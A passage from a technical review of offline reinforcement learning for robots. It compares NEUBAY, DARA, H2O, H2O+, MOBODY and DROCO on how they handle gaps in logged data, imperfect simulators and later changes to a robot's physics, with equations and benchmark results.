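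NEUBAY was competitive with the best conservative methods but did not beat them overall. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, the best rival scored 83.6. On NeoRL's versions of these tasks, NEUBAY scored 64.7 and the best rival 73.3. NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven of the 33 datasets. On the eleven D4RL datasets with results for both methods, NEUBAY averaged 82.5 and APE-V 72.7.

Ni and colleagues also grouped the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Broad coverage again seems to have helped, here with a method designed to cope with uncertainty.

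### Varying the penalty and removing the memory

Ni and colleagues added a penalty back to NEUBAY at several strengths and changed nothing else. This is one of the clearest tests of how the amount of pessimism affects an algorithm, although it did not vary the robots' physics. The table gives average normalised scores and leaves out five datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
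|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On D4RL's walking and running tasks, a small penalty made little difference, but a large one hurt performance badly. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty removed most of the score. The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings were tuned for that version. The tuning also used trial runs in the true environment, as it does for most of the rival methods.

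Some large gains don't show in the averages. On Hopper's medium data, a penalty of 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but no single setting was best everywhere.

In another test, Ni and colleagues replaced the policy with a static one that has no memory. In the mazes, the average score fell from 43.2 to 1.3, which they attribute to uncertainty about the maze's layout, which the robot has to work out as it moves. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, the average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on NeoRL's it rose from 64.7 to 66.8.

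The D4RL loss came mostly from Hopper's medium-replay data, where the score dropped from 110.6 to 47.2. Without that dataset, the static policy would have been slightly ahead, 78.4 to 77.4. Much of NEUBAY's success on these robots therefore came from how it trains, and little from adapting during the episode.

### Gaps in the data and changes after it

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper by Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), distinguishes uncertainty caused by gaps in the data from uncertainty caused by changes since the data was collected. Three of its four authors also worked on NEUBAY.

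In the two-lever example, the logs contain no data on the second lever, so the ensemble includes a range of payout probabilities for it. But if the first lever wears out after data collection and now pays only 10% of the time, every model still gives it about a 50% chance of paying, because that was its rate in the logs, and a belief over these models cannot represent the worn lever.

The experiments on APE-V and NEUBAY all concern gaps in the data:

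| Experiment | What the policy has to work out | What differs from the data |
|---|---|---|
| APE-V, four doors | Which class a new photograph belongs to | New photographs, same rules |
| APE-V, Procgen mazes | The route through a new maze | New mazes, same rules |
| APE-V, D4RL | Which value estimates to trust | Nothing |
| NEUBAY, two levers | How often the untried lever pays | Nothing about the logged lever |
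| NEUBAY, D4RL and NeoRL | How the robot moves outside the logged states, or where the walls are | Nothing |

The evidence that memory helps after conditions change comes from other methods. FORL, for example, used a ball's recent movements to correct a sensor offset that was absent from its training data, but it was built for that particular fault.

Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that offline training should prepare a policy to improve after deployment. They call such a policy an adaptive prior and say it needs memory, a tendency to explore and the ability to correct its mistakes. The improvement may come from memory alone, from planning during the episode, or from further training. They worry that strong pessimism can make an action so unlikely that the policy hardly ever tries it again, even when the action would now work.

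The paper contains no experiments. It says existing benchmarks rarely measure adaptation and names ODRL as one of two notable exceptions. It proposes running a policy for several episodes in each of a range of environments, some like the data and some altered, and letting the policy remember earlier episodes. Benchmarks would report the return for each episode as well as the total. If one policy scores 60 in each of three episodes and another scores 30, 70 and 80, their totals are equal, but the second has learned to cope with the new conditions.

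### When the belief is wrong

Adaptive policies depend on the quality of their ensembles. The members usually learn from the same logs, so they can all make the same mistake. Ni, Jain and colleagues note that exact posteriors usually can't be computed and that ensembles are a common substitute. NEUBAY's average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 65.9 when its ensemble had 5 models instead of 100.

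How much a wrong belief reduces the return depends on whether the policy can recover from a bad choice. In the ten-step example, let $p$ be the chance that the first try is the good action. When mistakes are reversible, trying earns $8 + 2p$ on average, which beats the safe return of 2 whatever $p$ is. When a mistake ends the episode, trying earns $20p - 10$ on average, which beats 2 only if $p$ is above 0.6. If an ensemble estimates $p$ at 0.7, the predicted average return from trying is 4. But if the true chance is 0.5, trying earns 0 on average, which is worse than the safe return.

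A harder problem arises when the real environment isn't among the possibilities. The weights always add up to 1, so the least inaccurate member gains weight even if all of them are badly wrong. Suppose a robot trained on a dry floor steps onto ice, and APE-V's two Q-functions have errors of 5 and 6. The update gives the first more than 99.99% of the weight, although neither fits. The policy would then act as if it had identified the floor. NEUBAY's theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the posterior includes the true environment.

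*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a pessimistic penalty for a related reason. Its algorithm, BA-MCTS, learns several models and updates its belief in each using the probability that model gave to the observed outcome, which is closer to the exact Bayesian rule than APE-V's update. It then searches ahead through possible actions and outcomes. In some regions no model may be accurate, and reweighting the models can't fix that, so BA-MCTS lowers the reward wherever they disagree about the value of an action. This penalty wouldn't protect against the ice if every model predicted a normal step, because it works only when the models disagree.

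A wider set of environments could help with changed physics. If a robot's motors may weaken, the designer could include models with weak motors, much like training a policy on simulated faults. The policy could then recognise a weak knee from its first few steps and command more torque. The designer cannot get these models, or the likelihood of each fault, from the healthy robot's logs. Ni, Jain and colleagues suggest using large models trained on many kinds of physical data instead.

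The strongest argument for keeping some pessimism is that some trials cannot be undone. A wrong guess in the room with four doors wastes only a few steps, but a walking robot that tests a risky stride may fall. Ni and colleagues recommend adding penalties back where safety is critical, and Ni, Jain and colleagues accept that moderate conservatism may still be necessary.

The Hopper results offer only mixed support for this. A fall ends the episode in that task. A penalty of 0.2 raised NEUBAY's score from 24.5 to 40.1 on D4RL's random data and nearly doubled it on the medium data, but lowered it by 6 to 22 points on all three NeoRL Hopper datasets.

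## Logged data combined with an imperfect simulator: H2O and DARA

DARA and H2O, two methods from 2022, train a policy on both a small log from the robot (the target domain) and plentiful data from a simulator (the source domain). The log is accurate but covers few situations, since a healthy robot's log contains no falls on ice and few awkward postures. A simulator can produce millions of both, but no simulator matches the robot exactly, so some of its data is wrong.

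Methods such as RFQI rely on assumptions about how the physics might change. DARA and H2O can measure part of that change, because the logged data was collected under the physics the policy will face.

### Why pooling the data can mislead

Suppose the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones. In the simulator, a long stride lands upright in a state worth 10, while the real robot falls, which is worth 0. If the pooled data contains 90 simulated examples of the stride and 10 real ones, a Q-network trained by least squares values the stride at 9. Adding simulated examples moves the estimate closer to 10, although the correct value for the real robot is 0.

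Ordinary pessimism doesn't catch this error, because the pooled data covers the long stride well.

In *DARA*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022) tested pooling on D4RL's robots. They kept a tenth of each dataset as target data, then added ten times as much source data from robots with altered body mass. On Hopper's medium-replay data, this lowered CQL's score from 9.6 to 1.4. On Walker2d's medium data, it raised the score from 42.9 to 80.0, about the same as with the full target dataset. Pooling can therefore help when the benefit of extra coverage outweighs the harm from the added errors, but the learner cannot tell which simulated transitions are wrong.

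### Measuring the gap with two classifiers

DARA and H2O both estimate how much less likely the robot is than the simulator to produce a given next state. They borrow the technique from DARC, an earlier online method that trains two classifiers to tell target data from source data. The first classifier, $q_{sas}$, sees the state, the action and the next state. The second, $q_{sa}$, sees only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule,

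$$\log\frac{P_{\text{target}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{source}}(s' \mid s,a)} = \log\frac{q_{sas}(\text{target})}{q_{sas}(\text{source})} - \log\frac{q_{sa}(\text{target})}{q_{sa}(\text{source})}$$

Suppose a simulated long stride ends upright. The first classifier gives a probability of 0.2 that the transition came from the robot, and the second gives 0.5. The estimate is then

$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.8} - \log\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx -1.39$$

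Since $e^{-1.39}$ is about 0.25, the robot is only a quarter as likely as the simulator to land upright after that stride.

The second classifier separates differences in physics from differences in behaviour. If the simulated robot takes more long strides than the real one, both classifiers can classify a long stride as probably simulated. When both give it a 0.2 probability of being real, the two terms cancel and the estimated gap is zero. The imbalance between a large source dataset and a small target one also cancels, provided both classifiers train on the same mixture.

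An alternative to the classifiers is to learn a model of each domain's dynamics and compare the models' predictions. Liu and colleagues tried this on Hopper and found broadly similar performance, so they kept the classifiers for simplicity.

### DARA: a penalty on simulated rewards

DARA works with two fixed datasets and changes only the rewards in the source data. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t - \eta\log\frac{P_{\text{source}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}\right)\right]$$

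where the average is over episodes under the source dynamics. The first term, $r_t$, is the ordinary reward. The second is the classifiers' estimate with its sign reversed, so it is +1.39 for the long stride. The weight $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$, a reward of 1 becomes 0.86. If the robot is more likely than the simulator to produce the next state, the logarithm is negative and the reward rises.

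The logarithms add up over an episode, so the total reflects how small gaps compound. If the robot is a quarter as likely as the simulator to produce each of ten transitions, it is about a million times less likely to produce all ten. Liu and colleagues show that if higher returns mean a higher probability of success, the objective gives a lower bound on the log probability of success in the target domain.

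An existing offline algorithm then trains on the target data and the altered source data together. Training therefore steers the policy away from both unfamiliar actions and unrealistic outcomes.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the penalty with two simple maps, an open one for the source data and one with a wall across it for the target. A policy trained on the pooled data headed into the wall, while DARA's policy went around it. They then swapped the maps, so that only the source had the wall. With source data alone, DARA could not find the new shortcut, because the source data lacked that route and adding a penalty does not create it. DARA gradually found the shortcut as they added up to 10,000 target steps to its training data.

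### How much the penalty helped

The main tests covered several offline algorithms and two changes to the source robots (altered body mass and noisy joints). The policies always ran on the original D4RL robots. The table shows the paper's scores averaged over eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets with altered mass.

| Algorithm | All target data | A tenth of it | A tenth plus source data | The same with DARA |
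|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 42.5 | 23.6 | 33.0 | 36.8 |
| CQL | 55.0 | 27.7 | 32.2 | 44.2 |
| MOPO | 30.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 8.7 |

Source data helped BCQ and CQL on average even without the penalty. The penalty added 4 more points for BCQ and 12 for CQL, but neither algorithm regained all the performance it lost when the target data was cut. MOPO remained far below its original score.

DARA also did better than training on the source data and then fine-tuning on the target data in 67 of 80 comparisons.

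A moderate penalty helped, but too large a penalty was worse than none. On Hopper's medium data, CQL scored 44.9 without the penalty, 59.3 with $\eta = 0.1$ and 37.1 with $\eta = 0.5$. Few studies test directly how much caution about physics is useful.

Liu and colleagues then used a real four-legged robot, collecting one or two million steps in a simulator and 30,000 on the robot. The robot could not measure its own position, so its log contained no rewards and could be used only to train the classifiers. The policies learned entirely from simulated transitions with altered rewards. The table gives the average distance, in metres, that the robot covered in 300 steps among obstacles.

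| Algorithm and source data | Without DARA | With DARA |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ, medium | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| BCQ, medium-expert | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| BCQ, medium-replay-expert | 1.27 | 1.55 |
| CQL, medium | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| CQL, medium-expert | 0.77 | 1.32 |

These distances imply average gains of about 32% for BCQ and 61% for CQL, although the paper reports 25.9% and 30.9%. The penalty had much less effect on a flat floor. CQL's policies covered about 1.8 and 2.0 metres there with or without it, so the simulator was probably already accurate enough for that setting. MOPO's policies didn't walk at all.

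### H2O: practising in the simulator

A fixed source dataset shows only what earlier policies did in the simulator. H2O, short for hybrid offline-and-online, lets the policy keep practising there while it also learns from the robot's log. Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, train its Q-function to minimise

$$\beta\left(\log\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\delta^2] + \frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{target}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{source}}(s' \mid s,a)}\,\delta^2\right]$$

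Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the real log, $\mathcal{B}$ is the store of simulated transitions, and $\delta$ is the Bellman error, the difference between a Q-value and its training target. The objective has four parts:

- The sum with weights $\omega$ lowers Q-values, most strongly where the simulator departs furthest from the robot.
- The average over $\mathcal{D}$ raises the Q-values of actions in the real log. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of these first two parts, which together resemble CQL's penalty.
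- The first squared error fits the Q-function to real transitions.
- The last part fits it to simulated transitions, but gives less weight to outcomes that the robot is unlikely to produce.

Suppose two simulated strides have the same Q-value, and their estimated gaps are 1.5 and 0.5. Their weights $\omega$ are then 0.75 and 0.25, so training pushes down the first stride's Q-value three times as hard as the second's. The last part handles the outcome separately. With the classifier outputs from the earlier example, it counts the upright landing a quarter as much as a transition that the two domains produce equally often.

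For a simplified version of the objective with values stored in a table, the penalty amounts to subtracting

$$\beta\,\frac{\omega(s,a)-d_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}{d_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)+d_{\pi}(s,a)}$$

from the reward, where $d_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $d_{\pi}$ are the frequencies of the state and action in the real log and in the simulated runs. If the action accounts for 3% of the total gap, 1% of the log and 3% of the simulated steps, the penalty is 0.5$\beta$. If the action is common in the log and the gap is small, the expression becomes negative and the reward rises. H2O is thus pessimistic in some places and optimistic in others.

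### H2O in simulation and on a robot

Niu and colleagues used the ordinary HalfCheetah as the "real" robot and its D4RL data as the logged data. One imperfect simulator had twice the normal gravity, another had 0.3 times the normal friction, and a third added random noise to every action. The returns in the table are averages over the three simulators.

| Real data | SAC, simulator only | CQL, real data only | DARC | DARC+ | H2O |
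|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3,778 | 6,066 | 5,536 | 5,689 | 7,048 |
| Medium-replay | 3,778 | 5,774 | 5,248 | 5,159 | 6,496 |
| Medium-expert | 3,778 | 3,748 | 6,362 | 2,931 | 5,577 |

DARC uses the real data only to train its classifiers, while DARC+ also trains the policy on it. H2O did best in all six tests with medium or medium-replay data. DARC did best in all three with medium-expert data, though two of its leads were very small.

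The medium-expert row probably makes both methods look better than they are. CQL earned less there than with medium data, even though half of the medium-expert data comes from an expert. In DARA's tests on the same robot, CQL did better with the medium-expert data.

Niu and colleagues also removed H2O's parts one at a time, using medium-replay data and the simulator with doubled gravity:

- Full H2O: 6,813
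- The same penalty at every simulated state and action: 6,675
- No penalty at all: 6,501
- No reweighting of simulated transitions: 4,721
- Neither penalty nor reweighting: 5,290

Reweighting added about 2,100 points, while the penalty added only about 300 and made the result worse when used without reweighting. Correcting the simulator's outcomes therefore mattered much more here than being pessimistic about them, although this is a single task. With fixed datasets, however, the DARA paper found that penalising rewards usually beat reweighting, for example by 59.3 to 43.3 with CQL on Hopper's medium data.

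The real-world test used a robot that balances on two wheels at the ends of its legs. Niu and colleagues recorded 100,000 time steps under human control. Their simulator modelled sliding friction poorly and left out the motors' dead zones, in which small commands produce no movement.

When the task was to stand still, H2O's policy became steady after 11 seconds. CQL's policy hit the ground and lost control at 12 seconds, and the SAC, DARC and DARC+ policies failed almost immediately. When the task was to roll forward at 0.2 metres per second, H2O kept close to that speed, while CQL went nearly twice as fast. The other three again failed at the start. Niu and colleagues also found that a high return in the simulator did not guarantee success on the robot.

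### H2O+ and the case for less pessimism

A year later, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *H2O+*, argued that H2O was too conservative because its CQL-style penalty discouraged exploration in the simulator. Their new version removes the penalty but keeps the reweighting. It also learns a second value function, $V$, from the real log alone, using IQL's method. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the training target is

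$$r + \gamma\left[\lambda V(s') + (1-\lambda)Q(s',a')\right]$$

If the next state's value is 6 based on the real log and 10 based on the Q-function, then $\lambda = 0.1$ produces a mixture of 9.6, so the real data lowers the estimate only slightly. In one test with doubled gravity, $\lambda = 0.1$ gave a return of 6,861, compared with 6,242 for $\lambda = 1$, which uses only $V$ for the next state's value. Removing the reweighting lowered the return to 5,579, again a larger loss than from setting $\lambda$ to 1.

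These are the average returns over a wider range of faulty simulators, including ones with stretched bodies and altered thighs:

| Robot and real data | CQL, real data only | IQL, real data only | DARC | H2O | H2O+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 6,066 | 5,605 | 6,054 | 6,896 | 7,187 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 5,774 | 5,207 | 5,863 | 6,573 | 6,947 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 3,261 | 3,390 | 1,624 | 2,738 | 3,596 |

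On Walker2d, H2O did worse than both algorithms that ignored the simulator. When the simulated walker's thighs were twice the normal size, H2O's return fell to 1,789. An imperfect simulator can therefore hurt performance even when the algorithm corrects for its errors. H2O+ avoided most of this loss, but it beat IQL by only about 200 points.

The size of the simulator's error only partly explains the results. When the HalfCheetah simulator had three times normal gravity, H2O and H2O+ still averaged 6,171 and 6,135, slightly more than CQL did without a simulator. A Walker2d episode ends if the walker falls, whereas HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so a wrong estimate may lower scores more in Walker2d.

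Niu and colleagues repeated the robot test on a carpeted floor with much less data (16,588 steps, or about 90 seconds of human control). H2O+ and IQL both kept the robot upright for more than 30 seconds. H2O+ kept it within 0.2 metres of its starting point, while IQL let it swing as far as 1.6 metres away. When the task was to roll forward, the robot followed the target speed under H2O+ but rolled backwards under IQL.

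H2O, which had succeeded in the earlier test, fell within 3 seconds in one task and within 4 seconds in the other. The smaller log is a likely reason, since H2O needs real data for its classifiers and value estimates, but the carpet may also have contributed. IQL used the same small log without a simulator and at least stayed upright.

### Filtering the source data

Another approach is to discard simulated transitions that look unrealistic. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a February 2026 paper, lists this as one of three main approaches, along with changing rewards and generating new data.

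IGDF filters by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a state and action reduces uncertainty about the next state. It trains a network to score real transitions above mismatched ones, then keeps the simulated transitions with the highest scores. OTDF uses optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the least total movement. It keeps simulated transitions that lie close to real ones, and also keeps the policy's actions close to those in the target data.

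Newer filters measure mismatch differently. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the values used as training targets, so a physical difference matters mainly if it changes those values. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces LoDADA, which estimates the mismatch separately for clusters of similar transitions. If a simulator is accurate while a robot's foot is in the air but wrong when the foot slips, LoDADA can keep the airborne transitions and discard many of the slipping ones.

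### MOBODY: learning the robot's dynamics from both sets

In *MOBODY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that penalties and filters both waste information. For example, a simulated stride with the wrong landing still contains useful information about how legs and bodies move. With either method, the policy learns mostly from regions where the two domains already agree, so it may never learn the best behaviour for the robot if that behaviour lies outside them.

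Their reply is to learn a model of the target dynamics from both datasets. The method, MOBODY, assumes that the domains share much of their structure but need different actions to reach the same next state. In the earlier example, a healthy knee needs a command of 10 newton-metres and a weak one needs 12.5. MOBODY trains one action encoder for each domain, so that both commands can have the same internal code. A shared network then predicts the next state:

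$$\hat{s}' = f\left(z(s) + \psi_{\text{target}}(z(s),a)\right)$$

Here $z$ encodes the state, $\psi_{\text{target}}$ encodes the action's effect on the target robot, and $f$ turns the result into a prediction. For source data, $\psi_{\text{source}}$ replaces $\psi_{\text{target}}$. A million simulated steps can therefore train $z$ and $f$, and the small target dataset is needed mainly to learn how the action's effect differs on the target robot.

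MOBODY generates new transitions from this model and trains the policy on them together with the target and source data. It lowers rewards where the predictions of an ensemble of seven models differ, and it keeps DARA's penalty on the source data. A cloning term keeps the policy near logged actions, with more weight where the estimated value in the target domain is high.

Guo and colleagues tested MOBODY on ODRL, where the target datasets have only 5,000 steps. The table averages the paper's normalised scores over gravity and friction tests on four robots. REAG is another method that changes source rewards, and IQL simply trains on the pooled data.

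| Gravity or friction multiplied by | IQL | DARA | REAG | MOBODY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 43.6 |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 32.8 | 27.2 | 42.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| All tests | 28.2 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 44.6 |

DARA did no better than pooling overall. MOBODY's advantage was largest under the most extreme changes, which supports the argument that penalties discard too much when the gap is wide. The comparison includes neither IGDF nor OTDF, so it doesn't show how MOBODY ranks against those filters. Under some changes, every method failed. On Hopper with five times normal gravity, for example, all of them scored below 10.

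The policy's training mattered as well as the model. These are MOBODY's average scores on the eight Walker2d tests with different parts replaced:

- Full MOBODY: 50.8
- CQL for training the policy: 40.5
- A dynamics model trained only on target data: 34.0
- Ordinary cloning without the value weights: 32.8

Ordinary cloning pulls the policy towards the simulated robot's commands, including those that are wrong for the real one. Ayabe and colleagues described much the same problem for weak motors. Pessimism did less harm when it favoured actions that suited the target.

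MOBODY's dynamics model was not always more accurate than one trained on the pooled data. On Walker2d with half the normal gravity, its prediction error was slightly larger, 1.93 against 1.87. Guo and colleagues tested MOBODY only on simulated robots, so it has no real-robot results to compare with the walking and balancing trials of DARA and H2O.

*Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) describes a simpler correction, HyMOPO, which uses the real log to learn how to adjust the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts a knee angle of 32 degrees and the log records 30, the adjustment is −2 degrees.

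### Where the penalties can fail

The classifier method needs the two domains to produce overlapping next states. Suppose the same action always bends the simulated knee to 32 degrees and the real one to 30. A perfect classifier can then tell with certainty which domain each transition came from, and the log-ratio becomes infinite. The total-variation distance behind RFQI's guarantee has a similar problem.

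DARA limits the log-ratio to values between −10 and 10, but if most simulated transitions receive the maximum penalty, the learner still can't distinguish slightly wrong ones from useless ones. Where a fall ends the episode, a constant penalty at every step also makes staying upright less rewarding. Guo and colleagues suggest that poor overlap destabilised DARA's training and sometimes made DARA perform worse than IQL.

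The classifiers also need enough target data. With CQL on Walker2d's medium-expert data, DARA scored 93.3 with a tenth of the target dataset but only 0.1 with a twentieth, which is still about 100,000 steps. With BCQ, its score fell less sharply, from 57.2 to 29.7. The policies also trained on the target data, so the drops may not come from the classifiers alone.

Small classifier errors distort the estimated log-ratio most where real data is scarce. If the two classifiers give target probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, the estimate is −0.04. If they give 0.01 and 0.02, the same one-percentage-point difference produces −0.70. Low probabilities are common in states that the robot's log rarely contains, which are also the states where the simulator would be most useful.

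Recent work tries to rely less on individual source transitions. *RIFT* (2026) starts from the idea that the relationship between low-reward and high-reward behaviour may transfer even when exact next states do not. Simulated tests remain common. For example, *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tenth of D4RL's data as target data and a million source steps from robots with frozen joints or altered bodies. The hardware trials of DARA, H2O and H2O+ date from 2022 and 2023, and each used a single type of robot.

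Even an accurate classifier describes the robot only as it was during data collection. If a motor wears out afterwards, DARA still favours simulated transitions that match the old motor, and H2O still gives them more weight. MOBODY's learned dynamics have the same limitation. DROCO, a later method, tries to prepare a policy for such changes.

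## A third set of physics at deployment: the DROCO experiments

A robot that learned from its own log and a simulator may face a third set of physics at deployment, once its joints have worn. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* that methods such as DARA address only the gap between the simulator and the robot's log. Researchers usually test these methods in the unaltered target environment, so the tests don't cover the third set.

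The DROCO paper uses "train-time robustness" to mean tolerance of mismatched source data, and "test-time robustness" to mean tolerance of changes after training. Other papers use "robust" for either. *Transport or Discard* (2026) uses it for selecting usable source data when much of the data does not fit the target. *Hybrid Cross-Domain Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for handling the worst case over possible dynamics, and uses an imperfect simulator because robust offline methods need so much data.

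### A fragile policy with good training data

Qiao and colleagues first tested IGDF, which keeps the source transitions that look most realistic. The target data was D4RL's expert data for the ordinary Hopper, and the source data came from an expert controlling a Hopper with restricted joints. After training, they restricted the target robot's joints to three degrees of severity taken from ODRL. The table shows how much of its normalised score the policy lost.

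| Restriction of the joints | All target data | 10% of the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17.9% | 56.2% |
| Medium | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Hard | 72.4% | 86.5% |

An easy change to the robot's body shape had a similar effect, causing a loss of 21.8% with all the target data and 66.9% with a tenth of it.

Qiao and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on less data overfits to an inaccurate picture of the dynamics. The smaller dataset was a sample of the same expert's behaviour, so the amount of target data seems to matter as well as its variety. But the policy was probably weaker to begin with. In the paper's main tests, IGDF scored 70.1 with a tenth of the data, so a loss of 86.5% would leave a score of about 9.

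The source robot also had restricted joints, so its data showed how to hop with them. IGDF's filter may have thrown away some of the most useful examples.

### An ordinary update and a worst-case update

Qiao and colleagues' algorithm, DROCO, treats the two datasets differently. Let $V(s)$ be the value of the best action in state $s$ among those the behaviour policy might take. For a transition from the target data, DROCO uses the ordinary update:

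$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s')$$

For a transition from the source data, it uses the lowest value among states close to the recorded next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{\bar{s}:\,d(s',\bar{s})\leq\epsilon} V(\bar{s})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two states and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the search. The caution on source data has to account for both the simulator's errors and later changes to the robot. Qiao and colleagues apply no extra caution to the target data because it is accurate and scarce. They expect that doing so would lower performance and add little robustness.

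### From altered dynamics to nearby states

The second update is derived from the robust Bellman update, with an uncertainty set based on Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that outcomes must move to turn one probability distribution into another. The update considers states close to the logged next state instead of searching over possible dynamics.

Suppose a simulated stride leaves the robot leaning forward by 10 degrees:

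| Lean after the stride | Value |
|---|---|
| 8 degrees | 9 |
| 10 degrees | 10 |
| 12 degrees | 8 |
| 14 degrees (the robot falls) | 0 |

If altered dynamics can change the lean by at most 2 degrees, the worst outcome is 12 degrees, and the stride's value falls from 10 to 8. If a stride has several possible outcomes, the worst case replaces each one with the lowest-valued outcome within 2 degrees of it.

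The paper treats this as equivalent to the Wasserstein worst case, but the two can differ. The update limits how far each landing can move, whereas a Wasserstein limit applies only to the average movement. Moving half the landings from 10 degrees to 14 and leaving the rest at 10 also gives an average movement of 2 degrees, and it lowers the value to 5. The two limits agree when both the original and the altered dynamics are deterministic, as in the MuJoCo simulators, because only one outcome can then move.

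### Two guarantees and their assumption

Both guarantees require the search around each source outcome to be wide enough to include every outcome the target robot could produce from the same state and action. If the simulated robot leans 10 degrees and the real one leans 11, the search radius must be at least 1 degree.

The first guarantee concerns the mismatch between source and target. For states and actions in the source data,

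$$Q^{\star}(s,a) - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon K}{1-\gamma} \leq \hat{Q}(s,a) \leq Q^{\star}(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the learned value, $Q^{\star}$ is the best value achievable in the target domain with the behaviour policy's actions, and $K$ limits how quickly values change between neighbouring states. The simulator therefore can't make an action look better than it is. The lower bound is loose, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ the learned value may be too low by as much as $198\epsilon K$.

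The second guarantee covers later changes to the robot. With a radius of 3 degrees, the search covers leans from 7 to 13 degrees, so the real robot's lean of 11 can change by 2 degrees in either direction and stay within that range. For changes within this margin, the policy's true value from any starting state in the source data is at least the value DROCO learned. This guarantee is safe to rely on only if the margin limits every individual outcome, not just the average movement.

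The guarantee sets a minimum return, which may be far below the nominal return. A wider radius covers more wear but lowers the learned values, so the policy may perform worse on the unworn robot. A less accurate simulator also leaves less of the radius to cover wear.

### Seven models in place of a fixed radius

If the simulator is badly wrong, a radius wide enough to satisfy the assumption would include many states that the real robot never reaches. DROCO therefore trains seven dynamics models on the target data. For each source transition, every model predicts the state the target robot would have reached, and DROCO uses the lowest value among the seven predicted states instead of searching over nearby states.

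DROCO then applies part or all of this correction as a value penalty:

$$u = V(s') - \min_i V(s'_i), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\left[V(s') - \beta u\right]$$

where $s'_i$ is the prediction of model $i$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the simulated landing is worth 10 and the lowest of the seven predictions is worth 6. The penalty $u$ is 4, and the next state counts as 6 with $\beta = 1$, or 9.6 with $\beta = 0.1$. A value of $\beta$ below 1 compensates for a minimum that is too pessimistic, and one above 1 guards against models that are all too optimistic.

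The predictions may not cover every outcome the target robot could produce, so the assumption behind the guarantees may fail. The paper's bound on the resulting overestimate is weak. Even if the models' total-variation error is at most 0.05, the bound for seven models allows an overestimate of 52% of the largest possible value.

As with RRPI's ensemble, the models would also agree more closely as the target data grew, leaving little allowance for later wear. The radius in the theory is fixed, so it doesn't shrink as data is added.

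The second correction is the Huber loss, which DROCO applies to source data. It equals the usual squared loss for small errors but grows more slowly for large ones. With a threshold of 30, an error of 10 gives a loss of 50 under either function, while an error of 100 gives a loss of 2,550 instead of 5,000. A few badly wrong source transitions therefore have less influence on the Q-network.

### Scores after the robot changes

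The main robustness tests compared DROCO with IGDF and OTDF, a filter introduced in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint* (2025). All three trained on about a million source steps and a tenth of the D4RL target data.

Besides restricting joints and altering limbs, Qiao and colleagues used a minimum-Q perturbation, which moves the robot to the nearby state with the lowest estimated value. This changes the robot's true state, whereas RORL's attack of the same name changed only the sensor readings.

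The table gives normalised scores for policies trained on expert data, with restricted joints in the source domain. Most of the scores after a change are calculated from the percentage losses in the paper.

| Robot and change | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, unaltered | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| HalfCheetah, joints restricted (easy) | 54.4 | Below 40 | Below 24 |
| HalfCheetah, limbs altered (easy) | 39.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
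| HalfCheetah, minimum-Q at 0.2 | 41.9 | 21.0 | 7.6 |
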